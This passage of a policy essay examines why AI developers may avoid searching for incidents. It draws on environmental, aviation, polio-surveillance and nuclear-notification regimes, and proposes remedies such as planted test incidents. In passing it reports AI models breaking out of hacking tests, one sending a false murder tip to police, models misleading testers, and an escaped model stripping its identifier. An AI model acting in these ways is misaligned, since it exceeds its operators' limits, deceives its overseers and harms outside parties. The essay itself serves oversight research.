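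The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and can demand information that a company has not volunteered. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. In late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

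Different rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Reporting deadlines start once a provider knows of a possible serious incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The duty to investigate thoroughly begins only after the provider reports the incident, so it does not help providers find incidents they have missed. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

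### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

US federal law does not generally require AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they discover in testing. Other laws may apply if an incident exposes personal data or matters to a public company's investors (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026).

In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing this.

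The next day, three federal agencies published guidance that defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. Unlike most of the state categories, this one doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses. It asks developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root causes. This resembles a duty to investigate, but the guidance is voluntary.

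Even a requirement to disclose incidents immediately doesn't settle whether the deadline runs from the incident or from its detection. One of Anthropic's models sent the false murder tip to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. That was perhaps two weeks at most after detection, but the police complained of a delay of about two months. A rule that measured only from detection would give a company no reason to review its transcripts sooner.

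The federal process remained unfinished in early November. At the end of that month, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

### When a bad test result requires costly safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks can also give them a reason to avoid testing. The frameworks usually name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Those safeguards may delay a release or make a product less useful.

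Suppose the safeguards would cost a developer $20 million, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a test will show the model needs them. If the framework requires safeguards only after a positive test, testing adds an expected cost of $6 million, while skipping the test adds none. If the framework requires safeguards unless a test rules the danger out, skipping the test costs $20 million and testing still costs $6 million on average, so testing saves the developer an average of $14 million, minus the price of the test. The calculation leaves out the harm a dangerous model could do, which gives any developer some reason to test.

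Anthropic followed the second approach in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but it released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. A company can still weaken such a rule by deciding that an easy test is enough to rule the danger out.

Several companies have published safety results late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report on its safety tests about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release, so the late report does not necessarily mean that xAI skipped the tests.

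Some tests may also have been rushed. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of some models from months to days, and linked this to pressure to release new models quickly.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on losing control of a model, but had not published them. The complaint shows how a published framework can help outsiders notice when a developer has not released what it committed to release. It does not establish that OpenAI failed to make the assessments or broke the law.

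No public evidence shows that any of these companies skipped, delayed or weakened an evaluation to avoid a legal duty or the cost of safeguards. Haste is a better-supported explanation for the shortened tests. The delays at Google and xAI, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1, came before SB 53 took effect. But avoidance would be hard to detect, because a company can truthfully blame a deadline for a short test even if some of its managers are relieved not to know more.

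### The risk of leaving a written record

A developer that runs tests may still hesitate to write down what it finds. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep such records and lets outsiders examine them. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opposing lawyer. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), in which Ford's own crash tests helped a boy burned in a Ford Pinto win punitive damages.

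Casper and colleagues think mandatory documentation would reverse this incentive. If every developer had to record its risk assessments, courts could compare a careless company's records with those of its competitors, and having few records would no longer be an advantage. They accept that the records might lead to more lawsuits or stricter regulation, but argue that a democratic society should not be shielded from information about the products it uses.

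Their evidence comes from general legal advice and older industries, not from the files of AI companies. The data breach interviews make the argument more plausible, since many lawyers openly told investigators not to write reports. Hoefer sees the same danger in AI incident reports, because a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The state laws exempt these reports from public records requests, but a plaintiff may still be able to obtain the company's own copy through discovery.

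## Rules that counter the incentive not to look

The new AI laws mostly let developers decide how hard to look for incidents, but legislators and regulators in other fields have tried to make looking the better choice. In terms of the leaking tank inequality, a rule can add a penalty for not looking, reduce the burden of reporting, or raise the chance that outsiders find the incident anyway. It can also preserve evidence for a later search or make organizations show how hard they searched.

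### Making ignorance costly

A constructive knowledge rule penalizes a firm for failing to act on an incident it should have found. The rule requires little work from a regulator, because nobody examines what the firm did until an incident comes to light, and it lets each firm choose how to look for incidents. It fails when nobody outside the firm would notice the harm. A manager who skipped a soil sample may also defend the decision by arguing that most other plants skip them too.

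*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly sailed without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. The crew could have heard storm warnings on the radio, so the fault lay in not having the means to learn about the storm. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that never searched its test logs, even if its competitors had not searched theirs.

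A duty to investigate makes it a violation not to search, even if there was nothing to find. An inspector who finds that a company has no soil test results does not have to prove that its tank leaked or what the manager was thinking.

This allows much smaller penalties. In the example of the leaking tank, the penalty for not looking had to be $50 million, because the firm had only a one in 200 chance of paying it. Suppose the law instead requires the survey, and inspectors ask one plant in five for its results. A fine of $1.25 million for having no results would be enough, since both penalties have an expected cost to the firm of $250,000. Even a small firm could probably pay the lower fine.

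The drawback is that every plant must search, including the 95 per cent with no leak. At $100,000 a survey, plants would spend $2 million for each leak they found. That is worthwhile if an early warning spares the neighbours $20 million of harm, but not if the leak would have done little damage.

A cheaper version of the duty requires plants to take samples only after a warning sign, such as the low gauge reading. But a manager can evade it by removing the gauge, so the law also has to require the gauge. US milk testing for bird flu combines the two steps, with routine samples from silos and a search for infected herds after a positive result.

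### Token compliance

A firm that has to search for problems may search badly. US air pollution rules require oil refineries to check thousands of valves and other parts for leaks with a probe. In a 1999 enforcement alert, EPA reported that 17 refineries had found leaks in an average of 1.3 per cent of the parts they checked, while its own inspectors found leaks in 5 per cent. The work is tedious, and a technician who moves the probe too quickly or holds it too far away will get a clean reading. Refineries had to repair the leaks they found, so managers had little reason to slow the technician down, although the gap does not show that anyone wanted clean readings.

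Regulators, too, can prefer not to know about problems. Juraku and Sugawara, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's governance of nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. This let serious safety problems persist while everyone followed the formal procedures.

Regulators can make it easier to judge whether a search was adequate by prescribing the method. The refinery rules specify how to hold and move the probe, which makes shortcuts easier to prove. Prescribed methods suit valves, which change little from year to year, better than AI models, whose tests can become obsolete within months. A looser standard, such as the EU's requirement of up-to-date evaluation methods, stays useful for longer but makes it easier for a company to defend a weak test.

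A regulator can also check a company's search by repeating part of it. Suppose a refinery reports that 1.3 per cent of its valves leak, and an inspector tests 200 of them at random. The inspector has about a 2 per cent chance of finding seven or more leaks if the report is right, but a nearly 90 per cent chance if the true rate is 5 per cent. One inspector can therefore check the work of a much larger team. The method is less useful when incidents are rare. Six of Anthropic's first 141,006 test runs contained an incident, so a regulator that reread 200 of them would almost certainly find nothing, however poor the company's own search had been.

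### Making reports cheaper

EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995 and took its current form in 2000, reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A fine normally has one part for the seriousness of the violation and another that recovers what the company saved by breaking the law. EPA waives the first part if the company meets all nine of the policy's conditions. It cuts that part by 75 per cent if the company meets every condition except the one that requires it to find the violation through an audit or a similar system.

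Suppose a plant saved $200,000 by postponing a repair and would owe another $1 million for the seriousness of the violation. It would owe at most $200,000 if it found the problem through an audit, and up to $450,000 if an employee found it by chance. The policy thus rewards looking as well as reporting. EPA also recovers the savings, which limits the side effect Murphy and Stranlund found in their experiment, where cheaper disclosure led students to take less care.

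The company must disclose the violation within 21 days of having good reason to believe it may have occurred, and before an inspector or whistleblower reveals it. It must normally fix the problem within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with EPA. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. A company cannot know before an audit whether it will find a paperwork error or a contaminated well, so this exclusion weakens the policy's promise for the companies whose searches would matter most.

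The policy also excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires. This is reasonable, since EPA would otherwise reward companies for doing what they must do anyway. But it means that combining a duty to investigate with a discount for self-reporting doesn't give the full benefit of both. Once the law requires the soil survey, the plant gets no discount for reporting a violation the survey reveals, and may be tempted to survey carelessly.

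The evidence that the policy led companies to find more is weak. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico, who had modelled the problem in 2000, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those EPA had found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they concerned reporting requirements more often and emissions less often than the ones EPA found. Companies may have searched mainly for minor problems, or found serious ones and kept quiet. EPA's inspectors may also concentrate on serious violations, which would make the disclosures look minor by comparison.

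Short and Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better. This suggests that some companies were searching in earnest, though those that made this commitment may already have been more willing to improve. Neither study could measure how many audits companies would have done without the policy.

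Confidentiality is another way to make reporting less risky. Since the 1970s, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, the system has received more than 2 million reports, partly because NASA does not regulate airlines and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. But the system encourages people to report problems they have already noticed, such as landing on the wrong runway, which is different from encouraging them to search for problems.

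Airlines can run software over the flight recorder data from ordinary flights to find problems such as landings that were too fast. In a 2001 rule, the FAA promised not to use data from approved programmes against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA receives the results in aggregated form. An airline can therefore search every flight without creating thousands of cases against itself. Airlines also gain a lot from the search because they can correct their training before an aircraft crashes, so the promise alone may not explain why they take part.

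Companies do not always join confidential systems. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar NASA system for trains, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality also makes it harder for injured people to learn what went wrong. Wei and Heim conclude that systems for learning and systems for holding companies responsible usually need opposite designs, and that governments may need to run them separately.

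### Making outside detection likelier

An independent tester can find what a company would prefer to miss, but companies often choose and pay the tester. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where the law required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

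The researchers randomly chose a group from 473 plants. For that group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had a second team recheck some readings, and later paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment made all these changes together, so it cannot show exactly how much each contributed. But China's central government also chose and paid the firms that ran its air monitors, and cities apparently still influenced those firms by giving them other contracts. The rechecks in Gujarat may therefore have been important. Illinois will have large AI developers hire and pay their own auditors, which is closer to the system that the Gujarat experiment replaced.

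Regulators can also inspect at random. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled inspections at some Gujarat plants and assigned the extra ones at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because officials were already good at guessing which plants were worst, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators. They estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A few random inspections are still useful for measuring how many violations occur at plants that nobody suspects.

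Whistleblowers cost a regulator less than inspectors do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent of those in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, though health care differs from other industries in many other ways.

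Even when nobody has found an incident, a whistleblower can reveal an instruction not to look for one. Employees say such instructions were given about Meta's research on children in virtual reality. A duty to investigate makes this evidence more useful, because the instruction itself is then a violation.

### Keeping the evidence

Strategic ignorance is riskier for an organization that keeps good records, because a new manager, a court or a regulator can search them later. How long it keeps them matters as much as what they contain. Anthropic's incident of January 2026 came to light only in August. If the company had deleted transcripts after 90 days, the evidence would have been gone by then.

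A duty to keep records costs less to meet than a duty to search them, especially when computers create the records automatically. But a duty to keep records fails if the system never records the important events or if the records are too disorganized to use. Storing records also creates a risk that thieves will steal them.

A look-back review uses old records. It can follow a settlement, as with EPA's capped penalties for late toxicity studies, or a discovery at another company. Aviation regulators respond to such discoveries with airworthiness directives. When one aircraft turns out to have a dangerous defect, the regulator can order every operator of that type to inspect its own aircraft, including operators that didn't suspect a problem.

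The same approach would have suited the AI incidents of July 2026. Anthropic searched voluntarily after OpenAI's disclosure, but a regulator with the power to issue directives could have told every large developer to check whether its hacking tests had an open internet connection and to report the result by a fixed date. This would have been less work than searching for every kind of incident. But it would have depended on the first company coming forward, and a company might hesitate to do so if it feared annoying its partners by setting off an industry-wide search.

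### Measuring whether anyone is looking

Health officials have an unusually good way to tell whether a country is searching for polio. The virus paralyses only about one in 200 people it infects, so a single paralysed child can mean that it has already spread widely. Health workers therefore look for every child under 15 whose limbs have suddenly become weak and limp, and send stool samples to a laboratory. Most of these children have another condition, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

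Other illnesses still cause paralysis where polio has disappeared. WHO expects a working surveillance system to find at least one case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and sets higher targets for countries at greater risk.

A country with 4 million children under 15 should therefore find at least 40 cases a year. If it finds 41 and none is polio, that is meaningful evidence that the country has no polio. If it finds 12, it is probably missing about 70 per cent of paralysed children, and it would probably miss a child with polio just as often. A country that should expect 40 cases would find 12 or fewer by chance less than once in a million years.

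A second target requires health workers to collect two adequate stool samples, at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, from at least 80 per cent of the children. In this country that means 32 of the 40. Without this target, officials could count paralysed children and never test them for polio.

The system works partly because a health ministry loses nothing by reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome. Its weakness is that a national average can hide a district where nobody is looking for cases. In 2016 Nigeria found polio in Borno state after almost two years without a recorded case. Genetic analysis indicated that the virus had been spreading undetected for about five years, although Nigeria was well above the target nationally. Fighting with the armed group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of much of the area.

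Without a measure of search effort, a count of incidents can make careful organisations look worse than careless ones. Bilimoria and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this with blood clots after surgery, in *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*. Patients could compare American hospitals by their published clot rates. The researchers analysed Medicare records of 954,526 patients aged 65 or over who had had major operations, and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots.

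| Hospitals | Scans per 1,000 patients | Clots found per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter that scanned least | 32 | 5.0 |
| Quarter that scanned most | 167 | 13.5 |

The hospitals that scanned most did about five times as many scans as those that scanned least and reported 2.7 times as many clots, after adjustment for how sick their patients were. In a separate comparison, hospitals with more features associated with good care gave preventive treatment slightly more often, but also reported more clots. A hospital could have improved its score by scanning less.

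The remedy is to publish the number of scans beside the number of clots found. Readers could then see when a low clot rate came with few scans, although they still could not tell how many clots the hospital had missed. More scanning can also harm patients, because some of the extra clots it finds would never have caused problems, and the drugs that treat clots can cause dangerous bleeding.

### An expected rate for AI incidents

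AI incidents have no known background rate, as Guillain-Barré syndrome does. How often a model breaks out of a test depends on the model, the task and what the test allows it to do, and may change with each release. Anthropic's own figures ranged from one in 23,500 hacking tests to 1.5 per cent of runs on a task designed to prompt escapes, and neither figure shows how many incidents another developer should find.

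Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, might serve as a rough substitute. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If an AI developer reported several serious incidents but hardly any near misses, it would be reasonable to suspect that the developer was noticing only events too large to overlook. But nobody knows what ratio to expect for AI, and a developer could improve its ratio by reporting trivial errors as near misses.

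Planted test incidents are more promising, because whoever plants them knows how many there are. Airports already do this with baggage scanners. Software occasionally inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the scan of an ordinary bag, and supervisors see how often the operator notices.

Suppose an independent tester hides 40 realistic fake incidents among a developer's transcripts, and the developer's search finds 30. The search probably catches about 75 per cent of incidents like these, with a plausible range of roughly 59 to 87 per cent. If it also found six real incidents, the best estimate would be that there were eight and it missed two. A regulator could set a minimum detection rate, much as WHO sets a minimum for paralysis. A developer that found 59 out of 59 planted incidents could say with 95 per cent confidence that its search caught at least 95 per cent of them. Finding four out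 of four, as Anthropic's September scan did, is much weaker evidence.

The result applies only to incidents that resemble the planted ones. Testers could copy old incidents but might not anticipate new types. The model that searches the transcripts might recognise a fake and treat it differently. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a common training method, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. A few trusted staff at the developer would also need to know which incidents were fake, so that nobody shut down a data centre or called the police over one.

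Another check is to search the same transcripts twice, independently. If the first search finds 20 incidents and the second finds 15, with 10 in both, the first found two-thirds of the second's incidents. This suggests that its 20 are about two-thirds of all the incidents, which puts the total at about 30, including five that neither search found. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kinds of incident, as two closely related models might.

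### What the AI proposals would change

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organization GovAI, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already required reports. It recommends extending those requirements to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious events, better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner, rules on which data developers must preserve, trial safe harbours, and checks that developers have fixed the problems.

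Two of these recommendations would make it riskier for a developer not to look for incidents. If Hugging Face could have traced its intruder to OpenAI immediately, OpenAI would have had less to gain from not checking. Preserved data would let someone else search later. The wider reporting duty could discourage looking, because a developer that looked would find more that it had to report. The safe harbours are meant to offset that disincentive, but a developer could still wait for others to find its incidents. None of the seven recommendations requires a minimum amount of searching, and an independent investigation can begin only after someone has noticed a possible incident.

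Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries. They warn that vague definitions help companies avoid reporting, and cite a study of US laws on data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the key too. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about breaches. Wei and Heim also point out that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, which is an argument for letting another agency collect the reports. They do not cover how to detect incidents, so their proposals mostly concern what happens after someone knows about an incident.

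In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose starting with mandatory reports of a few severe, clearly defined events and voluntary reports of the rest. Developers that reported promptly would get a safe harbour unless they had committed misconduct or willful negligence. If that exception covered a deliberate decision not to look, the safe harbour would also encourage searching. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports are useful only if people can recognise a reportable event, and that a count of reports means little without figures on how often people use the model.

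One of their examples, a project called RADAR, suggests a stronger design. Academic researchers investigated suspected drug reactions themselves instead of waiting for reports, and found reactions that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed. Researchers could do something similar with AI developers' logs if the developers or the law gave them access.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, gives the industry's view in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It wants mandatory reports only for precisely defined incidents and prefers voluntary channels for most near misses, because too many reports would obscure the important ones. It also warns that if sharing information with each other triggers a duty to report it, companies "will rationally limit what they share". The Forum's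 members would benefit from narrow duties, but the same reasoning applies to searching for incidents.

The disagreement with GovAI over near misses may be partly avoidable. A law could require developers to report how many near misses they found and how many runs they searched, and let them share the details confidentially. Regulators would then receive fewer documents but could still notice a developer that hardly looked.

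*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, suggests that developers could pay a deposit and gradually get it back if they participate in good faith. The deposit is meant to encourage reporting, but a regulator could also tie the refund to passing tests with planted incidents. Unlike a fine, a deposit does not depend on the company still having money after a disaster.

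### What compulsory searching costs

A search for rare events produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a law required developers to run a monitor over a million tests, and one test in 23,500 contained an incident. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of incidents and wrongly flagged only one ordinary test in 1,000 would find 38 incidents and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The developer would have to sort through them if the law required it to check each alarm before reporting it, but if it could forward everything, that work would fall to the regulator, as it did to NCMEC when Amazon sent it a million reports.

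Regulators can lack the time to read reports even when the reports are sound, as EPA did with its reports on chemicals. An agency with a backlog gains little from making companies send more. A legislature that requires companies to look harder for incidents also has to pay for staff to read the results. Otherwise, the extra reports may give the public a false sense that someone is acting on them.

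Searches can also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Test transcripts usually contain no customer conversations, but incidents also happen in ordinary use, where a search would expose what people had told a chatbot. When the US government compels a search of customers' files, courts may exclude the resulting evidence. A duty limited to a company's own tests and internal use avoids most of these problems but misses incidents that happen elsewhere.

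Small firms bear a larger burden relative to their revenue because much of the cost of a search is fixed. A $100,000 survey costs 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 10 per cent for one with $1 million. REACH deals with this by requiring fewer tests from companies that make less of a chemical, and the American AI laws do so by exempting developers below a certain size from some or all duties.

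Such exemptions can cover dangerous products. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto research, published in June 2026, showing that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When people run a model on their own machines, its developer has no logs to search. Matias and Zhang would extend incident reporting to the businesses that deploy AI, make reports cheaper to file and set standards for conflicts of interest. A government could also do some of the searching itself, as US officials do when they sample milk, so small businesses wouldn't have to pay for it.

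### Governments that nobody can order to look

No authority can compel a sovereign state to search for its own accidents. WHO's members have promised to maintain disease surveillance, but Turkmenistan still reported no COVID-19 cases for years. Agreements between governments therefore depend more on outside detection and on each state's own reasons to look.

After the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It has 136 parties, including four international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

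The *1986 Convention On Early Notification Of A Nuclear Accident*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, covers facilities and activities from reactors to radioactive waste and power sources on spacecraft. If an accident at one of them may send a significant amount of radiation into another country, the state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The convention does not require states to run radiation monitors, but a separate 1994 treaty requires its parties to regulate and inspect their civil nuclear power plants.

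Other countries can detect a radioactive release without the responsible government's help, but detection does not force that government to admit to an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals and considered the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia the likely source. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so it is debatable whether the convention required a report.

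The United States and China announced a much less detailed arrangement for AI in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They said they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

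On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the planned US-China AI incident channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

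| | Nuclear convention | US and China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count | Accidents at listed facilities that may send significant radiation abroad | No public definition |
| When a state must report | "Forthwith" | No public deadline |
| What a state must do to find incidents | Nothing under this convention | Nothing announced |
| Who else might find them | Any country with radiation monitors | Victims, if they can identify the model |

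A channel can still be useful if both governments want to use it, for example to explain that an attack came from a runaway model and was not deliberate. But neither side has publicly promised to look for incidents, and a government that learns of few can sincerely say it has little to report.

Each government also has reasons not to report incidents to the other. A report that a model broke into a foreign network would show a rival how capable the model is. It might also expose a weakness in the developer's security or lead to sanctions. The other government is unlikely to discover most incidents itself, because a model that misbehaves inside a company's own computers leaves no sign that another country could detect. Even when a model attacks a foreign company, the victim may not know whose model it was.

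A shared minimum of monitoring would first need a definition of an incident that the United States and China could both apply without having to judge what a model intended. It could cover any case in which a model enters an outside computer system without permission. Each government would then have to make its developers keep records of certain tests for an agreed period and search all of those records with a method that had passed a test on planted incidents. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before it joins the agency's international one. The two governments could set themselves the same condition.

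The two governments could exchange figures on their searches without exchanging transcripts. A report of no incidents would be more informative if each government disclosed how many tests its developers had run, how many they had searched and how many planted incidents they had caught. These figures would still reveal something about the scale of each country's AI work, and either side could invent them. An outside body could check them only if both governments let it plant incidents in their developers' records, and neither has offered to allow this.

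Better tracing would require less trust between governments. If developers in both countries gave their agents identifiers that victims could read, each country could detect an attack on one of its companies by the other's agents and would know where to ask about it. A developer could remove the identifier from a secret model, and a model that had escaped its controls might remove it too. But when an ordinary test went wrong, each government would have to assume that the other might find out first.
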